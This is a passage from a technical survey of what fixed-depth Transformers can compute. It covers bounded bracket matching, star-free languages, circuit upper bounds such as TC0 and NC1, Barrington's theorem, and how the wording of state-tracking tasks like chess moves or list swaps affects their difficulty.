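Finally, the feedforward network permits the matching closing bracket and, if the count is below D, any opening bracket. If no bracket is open, the head selects a start symbol, and the string may end. With a third layer, the network can recognise whole strings as well as generate them.

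### How much memory the methods need

Yao and colleagues measure memory as the number of values a network stores per token, added up over its layers. Hewitt and colleagues had already shown that the least memory a recurrent network can use for this task is of order D log k.

| Network | Layers | Values per token | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-out matching | D + 1 | order D log k | order log n |
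| Counting and looking back | 2 | order log k | order log n |
| Recurrent network | 1 | order D log k | fixed |

The two-layer network needs to store only one bracket type per token, because it can look up the others in the input. Yao and colleagues call this a memory advantage over recurrent networks, but the advantage applies only to memory per token. A Transformer keeps vectors for every token it has read, while a recurrent network keeps a single state, so the Transformer uses more total memory on a long input. It also needs higher precision, and its running time grows with the square of the input length rather than linearly.

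### A precision bound that turned out to be wrong

Yao and colleagues also stated a lower bound on precision, a theorem that no hard-attention network can recognise even Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. The intuition is that with so few bits, the network cannot give each of n positions a different code.

The theorem is false. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, built a fixed-precision network that recognises Dyck-(1,2), and the method extends to any k and D. They also report that one of the earlier paper's co-authors told them a lemma in the theorem's proof is false.

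The network matches brackets from the inside out without numbering the positions. To find the nearest unmatched token on the left, a head gives all unmatched tokens the same score. A mask hides the current position and everything after it, and the tie-breaking rule picks the rightmost of the unmatched tokens that remain. The mask and the tie-breaking rule therefore supply the order of the tokens, so the network uses no bits of its vectors to store positions.

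### The star-free languages

The same paper shows that this kind of network can recognise exactly the star-free languages. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation that stands for "any number of repetitions". For example, Dyck-(1,1), which consists of the strings `()()()…`, can be described without repetition by what it excludes. Its non-empty strings are those that do not start with `)`, do not end with `(`, and contain neither `((` nor `))`.

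An equivalent condition is that repeating a string never makes the language's automaton cycle through two or more states. Parity fails this condition because reading 1 repeatedly keeps switching the automaton between two states. Dyck-(k,D) meets it for every k and D, because repeating a block of brackets either eventually breaks a rule or leaves the stack unchanged after each repetition.

Yang and colleagues prove that Transformers with unique hard attention, strict masking and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. Strict masking means that a position cannot attend to itself. One direction of the proof uses the fact that a hard-attention head copies the vector of a single position. Since there are finitely many possible input vectors, each layer can produce only a fixed, finite set of vectors, and a formula of temporal logic can describe when each one occurs. Temporal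 logic describes sequences using operators such as "since", and logicians already knew that it defines exactly the star-free languages.

For the other direction, they turn each such formula into a network. They also show that heads that look only to the left are sufficient, as long as the network gives its answer at the last position. A hard-attention network with causal masking can therefore also match brackets with bounded nesting.

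Small changes to the assumptions affect which languages the network can recognize. If positions can also attend to themselves, the network can no longer distinguish a symbol from several copies of it in a row, and it can no longer recognize some star-free languages. With certain periodic position encodings, it can recognize every regular language in AC0, but still not Parity.

### What fails with fixed precision

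Softmax attention is weaker than hard attention at fixed precision. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, analysed softmax networks with strict masking and no position encodings. When a head spreads its attention over too many positions, the weights all round to zero, so its output is the same as if it had no positions to attend to.

A second layer can partly fix this by attending only to qualifying positions where the first head still detected an earlier qualifying position. There are never many of these, so the network can determine whether any earlier position met a condition, however long the input is. Li and Cotterell prove that such networks can compute exactly what can be built from yes-or-no answers of this kind. These networks cannot pick out the latest of many identical tokens, which bracket matching requires.

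These Transformers recognise only languages whose automaton never returns to a state it has left. Even the automaton for Dyck-(1,1), which has one bracket type and no nesting, returns to its "nothing open" state after every pair, so these Transformers cannot do bounded bracket matching. In the accompanying training experiments, networks were 100% accurate on strings longer than those in training for every language that meets this condition, and consistently made errors on languages that do not, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

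The impossibility result for bounded bracket matching depends on combining constant precision with softmax attention, since neither is enough alone. This version of the result also assumes that the transformer has no position encodings.

### Training on bounded brackets

Yao and colleagues trained Transformers with a single attention head on strings from Dyck-(8,10) of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. At the training lengths, networks with two or more layers were almost perfect with any of three position encodings. On the longer strings, even with ten layers, accuracy stayed near perfect only when the encoding was a single number, the position divided by 6,000. Sine and cosine encodings and learned encodings both generalised poorly, because their values for the later positions never appeared in training.

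They also compared a two-layer Transformer with a one-layer LSTM. To exceed 90% accuracy on the longer strings, the Transformer needed vectors of 20 numbers and the LSTM needed 40. For 95%, the Transformer needed 30 and the LSTM needed 50.

A further comparison covered 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and nesting depths of 3 to 15. In every language, the Transformer was more than 99.9% accurate at the training lengths and more than 94% accurate on strings up to twice as long. The LSTM's accuracy stayed below 80% on the three languages that combined many bracket types with deep nesting.

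These scores cover only the prediction of closing brackets, so they avoid the difficulty that Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks had with the cap on depth. A prediction counted as correct if the right type received more than 80% of the probability the network assigned to closing brackets. On ordinary text, the successful position encoding did slightly worse than learned encodings, with a validation loss of 1.55 against 1.31 in a language model trained on Wikipedia articles.

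### Attention that looks like a stack

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) looked for signs of a stack inside trained networks. They trained two-layer Transformers with four heads per layer on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. They did not cap the nesting depth, but a string of 50 symbols cannot nest more than 25 levels deep. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted all the permitted next symbols at every position.

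Half of their Transformers received an extra start symbol before each string, which made a large difference on longer strings.

| Network | Dyck-2, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102–126 | Dyck-4, 76–100 | Dyck-4, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start symbol | 14.5% | about 0% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
| Transformer, start symbol | 93.3% | 58.8% | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| LSTM, no start symbol | 88.3% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 60.2% |

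Yang and colleagues suggest that the start symbol helps the network tell positions apart. If a string begins with a row of opening brackets, an average over the symbols so far is the same at every position in the row. With a start symbol, the share of opening brackets is 1/2 at the first bracket, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third.

In the networks with a start symbol, second-layer attention was almost hard, and one head attended from each closing bracket to the last bracket still open, as in the two-layer construction. Ebrahimi and colleagues called a network compatible with a stack on a given string if, for every closing bracket that left others open, at least one head gave its highest weight to the last of these. With a start symbol, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths, and its correlation with accuracy was about 0.9 or higher across strings of 50 to 100 symbols.

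On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols, however, the Transformer without a start symbol had almost perfect accuracy and almost no compatibility. It must have solved the task in some other way, at least at those lengths.

### Why a single head can mislead

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, describe one way to match brackets when the nesting is bounded. The first layer gives each token a vector that depends only on its bracket type and nesting level. The second layer can then attend equally to all earlier tokens, provided that the contributions of every matching pair cancel out.

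For `[ ( ) ( )`, the second layer adds up the vectors of the brackets and the start symbol. Each round closing bracket's vector is the exact opposite of its opening partner's, so the two round pairs cancel, leaving only the vectors of the square bracket and the start symbol. A feedforward network can determine from this sum which bracket must close next. This method gives the same answer as the stack, but its attention is completely uniform, so the attention pattern contains no information about the brackets.

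Wen and colleagues prove that, for networks of this form, cancellation is both necessary and sufficient for optimal prediction at every length. If a matching pair did not cancel completely, inserting it into a string thousands of times would make the remainders outweigh the rest of the sum, even though the correct next bracket would not change.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, and training finds a variety of them. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. They measured the variety by averaging the squared difference between two attention patterns on the same string over networks trained from 40 random starting points. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without,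 compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer's output to one particular form reduced it to 0.24, so the variety depends on how constrained the network is.

Weight matrices are no more reliable than attention patterns. Wen and colleagues prove that one can prune a large random Transformer into two networks that share any chosen matrix but compute different functions.

A stack-like attention map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a stack, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the network can't match brackets. The cancellation condition was more useful, because networks that violated it more tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Wen and colleagues then penalized networks during training when putting complete bracket pairs in front of a string changed the predictions for that string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy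 on long strings.

### Testing the whole network

More recent work intervenes in trained networks to try to establish what they compute. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate an entire small Transformer into a program whose operations correspond to attention and feedforward steps, then remove every part that has little effect on the output. They accept the simplified program only if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the original network's at every scored position.

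For bounded brackets, the method produced programs that count brackets. It often found short programs for networks that stayed accurate on longer inputs, but did not succeed on networks that were inaccurate on those inputs. The programs replace layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation, so the networks seem not to rely on the normalisation step that Yao and colleagues used to turn averages into directions.

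*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) trained a linear readout to predict the stack's depth at each token from a network's internal vectors. Removing the direction the readout used reduced the network's accuracy to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than a successful readout alone, because the network might not have used the information that the readout found. But the experiment used languages that a counter can handle, so it supports the counting step more than the search for a particular bracket.

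### From brackets to grammars

Brackets are a simple case of hierarchical structure. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of others, for example "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". Applying the rules until only words remain produces a tree. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct Transformers for grammars in which every branch of the tree has the same length d and no symbol can contain itself.

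Their network has d Transformer layers, followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers. Each Transformer layer processes one level of the tree, starting from the words. An attention head gathers the symbols that belong under the same parent, and the feedforward network looks up which rule produces them and records the parent. The remaining layers work back down the tree to find which words may come next.

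These grammars produce only finitely many sentences, so a large enough lookup table could also handle them, but the construction is much smaller. The number of states a finite automaton needs for such a grammar grows exponentially with d, while the number of layers in the construction grows only linearly with d. This is only an upper bound on the layers needed, because the result does not show that a network with fewer layers would fail.

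The number of possible tree shapes limits the construction, because each layer needs a separate attention head for every shape, with attention weights that depend only on position. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no tight bound for real text such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammatical trees. They compare their construction with experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained 12-layer Transformers on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens. Those networks almost always generated valid sentences, and a linear readout could recover the grammar's hidden symbols from their internal vectors.

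## What upper bound holds for every fixed-depth Transformer?

A fixed-depth Transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. This holds for softmax attention and for any setting of the weights. Matching brackets nested without limit is in TC0, so the bound does not rule it out. The bound rules out the hardest state-tracking tasks only if an unproved conjecture is true.

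### Turning a layer into gates

The proof builds, for each input length n, a circuit that gives the same answers as the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta trace the method to Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), who replaced each part of each layer with a small block of gates and joined the blocks.

Most of the blocks can be lookup tables. Any yes-or-no function of m bits can be written as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each input on which the answer is yes. The number of levels is fixed however complicated the function is, but the number of gates can grow to about 2ᵐ. Here m = c log₂ n for some constant c, so 2ᵐ = nᶜ, which is polynomial in n. With n = 1,024 and m = 20, for example, the table has at most n² entries, or about a million.

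Each token's vector has a fixed number of entries, each with order log n bits. A lookup table can therefore compute anything the network computes from one or two vectors: the queries, keys and values, the score for a pair of positions, the feedforward network and layer normalisation. The circuit computes all n² scores in parallel, and causal masking leaves some of them out.

A circuit of polynomial size can still be very large. Two vectors of 512 numbers with 16 bits each contain 16,384 bits, and a lookup table for them could need 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ entries. Threshold gates can do the same arithmetic with a far smaller circuit, but the theorem only requires circuit size to grow polynomially.

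The remaining step is attention, which combines information from all positions. Unique hard attention selects position j if its score is higher than every score to its left and at least as high as every score to its right. One AND gate over n − 1 comparisons tests this, and OR gates then copy the selected position's value vector. The whole network needs only AND, OR and NOT gates, so it is in AC0.

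For unique hard attention this is true at any precision, because a head only copies a vector from one position. With two symbols and 1,000 positions, there are at most 2,000 different input vectors. After a layer with one head, each vector depends on the old vector at that position and one copied vector, so there are at most 2,000², or four million, possibilities, and a 22-bit label is enough to identify each one. Over a fixed number of layers the count stays polynomial in n, so the circuit can work with short labels instead of the vectors.

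### Why averages need majority gates

Averaging hard attention and softmax attention both add as many as n numbers, which AC0 circuits cannot do in general. For example, if a head averages the bits of a string and the feedforward network compares the result with ½, the network computes majority, which is outside AC0.

A circuit with threshold gates can add any number of values in a fixed number of levels. For example, it can add the values 3, 0, 2 and 1 held at four positions.

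1. The circuit gives each position three wires and switches on as many as its value: 111, 000, 110 and 100. A number with order log n bits is at most polynomial in n, so this takes polynomially many wires.
2. For every t from 1 to 12, a threshold gate tests whether at least t wires are on. The tests up to t = 6 succeed and the rest fail, so the sum is 6.
3. Further gates write 6 in binary, and a lookup table divides it by 4 to give the average, 1.5.

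For softmax, the circuit first uses tables to compute exp(sⱼ) for each score sⱼ and multiply it by the value vⱼ. It then computes the sums Σ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ and Σ exp(sⱼ) and divides the first by the second. Negative numbers and numbers of very different sizes take some extra work.

So each layer becomes a block with a fixed number of levels. If each block has 20 levels, a 50-layer network becomes a circuit with 1,000 levels, whether the input has a hundred symbols or a million.

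### The bounds by attention and precision

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) proved the TC0 bound for averaging hard attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved it for softmax attention with logarithmic precision. Later papers by Strobl (2023) and Chiang (2025) refined these results. Part of the work was to show that a simple program can construct the circuits. According to Strobl and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal did this by showing how to quickly compute any gate's type and which gates it connects to.

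Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) showed that the bound drops to AC0 at fixed precision. Because very small attention weights round to zero, the circuit only has to count up to a constant, which AC0 can do.

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | any | AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Averaging hard or softmax | fixed | AC0 | Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma |
| Averaging hard | logarithmic | TC0 | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith; Strobl |
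| Softmax | logarithmic | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal; Chiang |

The upper bound in the second row depends on what the model rounds. Strobl and colleagues list another result, which bounds fixed-precision softmax networks by a logic with counting. That logic can express majority, so the bound is looser than AC0.

These classes are upper bounds, and a given kind of network may compute much less than its bound allows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that no network with unique hard attention can recognize certain AC0 languages. Softmax networks can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. When Strobl and colleagues wrote their 2024 survey, it was still an open question exactly which tasks softmax networks can compute with vectors of fixed length.

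The ceiling is also fairly high. TC0 contains sorting, and the multiplication and division of integers with any number of digits.

### Bracket matching is under the ceiling

Dyck-(k,D), which caps nesting depth, is a star-free language and so is in AC0, but Dyck-k is not, even for k = 1. Given a string of n bits, of which a are 1s, we replace each 1 with an opening bracket and each 0 with a closing one, put n opening brackets in front, and add m closing brackets at the end. The result is valid exactly when m = 2a. For 101, the valid string is `((( ()(` followed by four closing brackets. If an AC0 circuit recognised Dyck-1, running copies of it in parallel for every possible m would reveal a and so compute Parity, which no AC0 circuit can do. Since Transformers with unique hard attention stay within AC0, this gives a second proof of Hahn's theorem that they cannot recognise Dyck-1.

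Barrington and Corbett placed Dyck-k in TC0 in 1989. A circuit for it can work as follows:

1. Threshold gates compute dᵢ, the number of brackets open at each position i.
2. The circuit checks that no dᵢ is negative and that the last one is zero.
3. For every opening bracket at i and closing bracket at a later position j, it tests whether they are partners. They are if dⱼ = dᵢ − 1 and the count never falls below dᵢ between them.
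4. It accepts if all partners have the same type.

In `( [ ) ]` the counts are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The square bracket at position 2 and the round bracket at position 3 are partners of different types, so the circuit rejects the string. The circuit tests all the pairs, of which there are fewer than n², in parallel, and it needs threshold gates only for the counting.

Some papers nevertheless list bracket matching among the things that fixed-depth Transformers cannot do. For example, *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) states in its introduction that a fixed number of layers cannot match parentheses or evaluate Boolean formulas as the input grows. The claim about parentheses is a theorem for unique hard attention, but it is false for some softmax networks. The claim about Boolean formulas holds for softmax networks with logarithmic precision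 if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Neither qualification affects the paper's own theorems, which concern other tasks.

### What "outside TC0" assumes

The upper bound is a theorem, but showing that a Transformer cannot do a task also requires knowing that the task is outside TC0, which is unproved for most tasks of interest. Strobl and colleagues give the condition under which several of these tasks would be outside TC0. In the table, L is the class of problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time.

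| Task | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|
| Word problem of S5; evaluating a Boolean formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether two points in an undirected graph are connected | NC1 ≠ L |
| Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | L ≠ P |
| Permanent of a matrix | no condition |

If TC0 and NC1 differ, all these tasks are outside TC0. If they are equal, the word problem of S5 is in TC0, but the graph and grammar tasks could still be outside it, so it is safer to claim that these harder tasks are outside TC0 than to claim the same of the S5 word problem.

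Very little is known about what TC0 circuits cannot do. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P, in which case constant-depth circuits could solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. Even circuits with only two levels of threshold gates are hard to analyse. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026), Chen, Tal and Wang prove that some function needs about n²·⁵ such gates, the first improvement in a decade on a bound of about n². Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a bound larger than every power of n, for every constant number of levels, on a function in NC1. The function in their proof comes from a class believed to be vastly larger than NC1.

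The usual methods for proving lower bounds also face an obstacle. Many of these proofs also produce an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. But TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, no proof of that kind can establish a lower bound against TC0.

A small improvement on known lower bounds may be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, a threshold circuit with d levels needs at least n to the power 1 + c⁻ᵈ wires to compute Parity on n bits, with c about 2.41. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that if a bound of this form held for every c above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC1, then TC0 and NC1 would differ. With ten levels, the known exponent is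 about 1.00015, while c = 1.1 would require an exponent of about 1.39.

The question of whether TC0 differs from NC1 was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled many other open problems in the previous two months. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics on 6 October. His selection of the results closest to theoretical computer science, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes no title on separating TC0 from NC1.

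Later that month, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore also false. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from these hypotheses could still be true but are now unproven.

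The refutation does not directly bear on whether TC0 equals NC1, but it is a good reason to state the condition TC0 ≠ NC1 each time. "Fixed-depth Transformers with logarithmic precision cannot solve the word problem of S5 if TC0 ≠ NC1" is a theorem, but without the condition it is a conjecture. If the two classes were equal, Transformers might still be unable to solve the problem, but proving this would require a different argument.

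Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, but this separation does not settle the matter. It shows that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply whole numbers or other quantities without access to their binary digits, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. Boolean circuits can work on the individual bits and might be much more powerful. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow concludes that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

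### Limits that need no conjecture

The permanent is also the only task in the table with an unconditional impossibility result. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column of a square matrix, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits cannot do this if a simple program must be able to construct them. It follows that no fixed-depth Transformer with logarithmic precision and the same weights at every input length can do it either. This limit is weak in practice, because computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP, and nobody expects a single forward pass to do that.

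Communication arguments give unconditional limits on much easier tasks by bounding how much information can pass from one part of the input to another, whatever the network computes along the way. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou applied them in 2024 to function composition, where the input describes two functions g and f on n items and the network has to find f(g(x)) for a given x. For example, the input might list each person's manager, then each person's desk, and end with a name, and the network has to say where that person's manager sits.

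In a network with one layer, the query at the last position depends only on the name x and its position. The tokens that describe f can affect the answer only through their share of the attention sums. For each head, that share consists of d weighted sums, one for each number in the value vector, and one total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. These bits do not depend on g, and g(x) could be any of the n items, so the bits must determine the value of f for every item. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so this takes n log₂ n bits, and a layer that passes on fewer must fail on some input.

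The original base model had eight heads with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one such layer passes on 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. With 860 people, the task requires about 8,384 bits, so one layer is not enough. A second layer removes the problem, because the network can find the manager in the first layer and look up the desk in the second.

The argument is harder with several layers because a token's vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the input. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved that a causally masked network with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its width grows as some power of n. A comparable result without masking would be much harder to prove because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Majority gates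 are symmetric, so the difficulty is much the same as with TC0.

The unconditional result shows that for each number of layers, some composition task needs more. Each such task composes a fixed number of functions, so it is in AC0 and is easy for a network with enough layers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, then a stronger result holds, and there is a single task that no fixed number of layers can solve at every length.

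Sanford and colleagues also count communication, but their limits rest on a conjecture. They show that a group of machines with limited memory can simulate a Transformer, using a number of rounds of messages proportional to its number of layers. The simulation allows any computation on each token between attention steps, so the result does not depend on circuit classes. The conjecture, called "one-versus-two cycle", holds that such machines need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If it is true, no fixed number of layers is enough to tell whether a graph is connected, provided that the network's width grows more slowly than N.

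## Which state-tracking problems lie beyond that bound?

The standard example is tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps, which is outside TC0 unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. Tracking three or four objects this way is inside TC0, as is tracking light switches, counters and variables that take new values. Following a chess game or running a program can be as hard as the five-object problem, depending on how the updates are worded.

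### Three small word problems

The difficulty of a word problem depends on how its updates interact. Parity is addition modulo 2, so the order of the updates does not matter and counting the 1s is enough.

Each step of a program might set a variable to 2, set it to 4, or leave it alone. The order of these updates matters, but each write cancels all earlier ones, so one hard-attention head can track the variable's value by finding the latest write.

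The order of swaps matters, and no swap makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If a ball starts under the left of three cups, swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves it to the right. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to the middle.

There is still a shortcut for three cups. If we number the positions 0, 1 and 2, each swap moves the ball from position p to position s − p modulo 3, where s is 1 for swapping left and middle, 0 for middle and right, and 2 for left and right. After three swaps, the ball is at s₃ − s₂ + s₁ − p modulo 3. For a ball that starts on the left, the swaps left–middle, middle–right and left–middle give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is the right-hand cup. TC0 circuits can find the sign for each swap, which depends on whether an even or odd number of swaps follows it, and then compute the sum modulo 3.

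*MET-Bench* (2025), a test of entity tracking in text and images, uses this three-cup game. The text version is therefore in TC0, and the hardness of the five-object problem can't explain a model's failure on that version.

### Why the jump comes at five

The shortcut works because three-cup swaps break down into stages in which order doesn't matter. A group that breaks down completely in this way is called solvable.

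To test for this, we can pick two rearrangements x and y, then do x, do y, undo x and undo y. The combined result is called the commutator of x and y, and it leaves everything where it started exactly when the order of x and y makes no difference. All the commutators and their combinations form a group, and we can repeat the test on that group. The original group is solvable if enough rounds leave only the rearrangement that changes nothing.

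| Objects | Rearrangements | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With five objects, the process never runs out of moves. Suppose we rotate the objects at positions 1, 2 and 3, then those at 3, 4 and 5, then undo the first rotation and then the second. The result rotates the objects at positions 2, 3 and 5. This is another rotation of three objects, like the two we started with, so further rounds keep producing such rotations.

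This requires two trios that share only one position, and therefore at least five positions. With four, any two different trios share two positions, and their commutator is a pair of separate swaps, such as 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The order of these double swaps doesn't matter, so the next round of commutators leaves every position unchanged.

The 60 rearrangements that remain in the last row form A5, the smallest non-solvable group. Their number doesn't explain the difficulty, since addition modulo 60 also has 60 elements and is as easy as counting. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that, for one family of state-space models, k layers can track a group exactly when k order-independent stages are enough to build it.

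### Barrington's theorem

A problem is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 has a simple translation into it. The word problem of S5 is in NC1 because a circuit can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that it also meets the second condition by showing how to turn any NC1 circuit into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects.

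The thesis concerned branching programs, which are flowcharts that read one input bit at each step. Barrington proved that polynomial-size programs with only five possible states per step can solve every problem in NC1, which refuted a conjecture by Borodin and colleagues. Five states are therefore enough to compute majority. This is surprising because the obvious method needs a counter that goes up to n, but the program can reread the input many times.

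In the translation, each instruction specifies one input bit and two rearrangements, one to perform if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The full sequence of instructions returns all five objects to their starting positions if the circuit outputs 0, and moves them in a five-cycle if the circuit outputs 1. For example, the five-cycle (1 2 3 4 5) moves the object at position 1 to position 2, the one at 2 to 3, and so on, and moves the one at 5 to 1.

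A single instruction can represent an input bit. For a NOT gate, we apply the inverse of the five-cycle at the end, so the objects move only if the original output was 0. This adds no length, because the last instruction can include the extra rearrangement.

The AND gate uses a commutator. Suppose one program performs α = (1 2 3 4 5) when A is true, and another performs β = (1 3 5 4 2) when B is true. Two more programs perform α⁻¹ when A is true and β⁻¹ when B is true. We run the four in the order α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹.

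| A | B | Rearrangements performed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no change |
| 1 | 0 | α, α⁻¹ | no change |
| 0 | 1 | β, β⁻¹ | no change |
| 1 | 1 | α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹ | (1 3 2 5 4) |

In the last row, the object at position 1 moves to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. The objects end up moved only if both A and B are true. AND and NOT gates can together form an OR gate, and relabelling the positions turns any five-cycle into the one the next gate uses.

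Each AND gate joins four programs from the level below, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ instructions. For a depth of c log₂ n, this bound is n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. According to *A Note on Barrington's Theorem*, the method works for every non-solvable group, though the base may be larger than 4.

According to Barrington's later lecture, *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (2019), programs over S3, the rearrangements of three objects, can compute the AND of n bits, but only with exponential length. The lecture adds that the commutator trick fails for S4, but that nobody had ruled out simulating NC1 by some other method. If such a method used programs of polynomial length, TC0 would equal NC1, because the word problem of S4 is in TC0.

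The S5 word problem is therefore NC1-complete. If a fixed-depth Transformer with logarithmic precision could solve it, so could a TC0 circuit. That circuit could then solve every problem in NC1 through Barrington's translation, so TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

The task is just as hard if we ask only where one object ends up. A five-cycle moves every object, so checking whether one object is back where it started is enough to determine the circuit's output. Restricting the updates to swaps doesn't make the task easier, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. The shell game with five cups is therefore NC1-complete, while the usual version with three cups is in TC0.

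### Chess, code and coins

Merrill and colleagues show that the S5 word problem can be encoded in several more familiar tasks. In their chess version, the input is a position and a list of moves, each written only as its starting and target squares, and the output is the final position. They place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1.

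All of Black's moves are along rows or columns, so a rook or a queen could make any of them, and the list of moves isn't enough to tell which piece is which. Each of the 120 rearrangements becomes a fixed list of such swaps, and the rook ends on a8 exactly when the first object has returned to its place. The moves are legal in chess if draws by repetition are ignored.

In standard chess notation, the first move would be written Ra7 if the rook made it and Qa7 if a queen did. The latest move by Black's rook would then give its position, so this reduction would no longer work. Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make the task easier.

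Their list-swapping and coin-trading examples encode S5 more directly. The task is to find where the single 1 in `[0, 0, 1, 0, 0]` ends up, or who holds the one coin that isn't a dime. These tasks also become much easier if each update specifies what moves and where it goes.

| Task | Wording that encodes S5 | Wording that needs only the latest mention |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | a8 to a7 | Rook to a7 |
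| Code | `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]` | `x[1] = 0; x[3] = 1` |
| Coins | Alice and Carl trade coins | Alice receives the penny |

Merrill and colleagues point to an entity-tracking test by Kim and Schuster (2023) whose format is not NC1-complete. So entity-tracking problems can differ in difficulty even when they describe the same events, depending on their format.

Papers often leave out this dependence on wording. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists tracking chess moves and evaluating programs among the tasks strictly outside what Transformers can express. This is true only if TC0 and NC1 differ, and for chess the proof depends on the notation. The reductions are also worst-case results, so they show that some programs and lists of moves are hard, but not that ordinary programs or games are.

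### Evaluating a formula

Boolean formula evaluation is another NC1-complete problem. The task is to compute the value of a formula with its variables filled in, such as `((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0))`, which evaluates to 1. Barrington explains in a lecture that formulas and NC1 circuits have the same computational power. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof by Feng and colleagues (2023) that uses a reduction similar to their own.

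The hard formulas to evaluate are those with large subformulas on both sides of a gate. Brackets are not the main difficulty, since TC0 circuits can match them at any nesting depth, and deep nesting alone doesn't make a formula hard. In `(((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1)`, for example, each step combines the result so far with one new value. AND 0 sets the result to 0, OR 1 sets it to 1, and AND 1 and OR 0 leave it unchanged. Even if some steps also apply NOT, evaluating such a chain only means overwriting or flipping a single bit, which is in TC0 however long the chain is.

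### Four levels of state tracking

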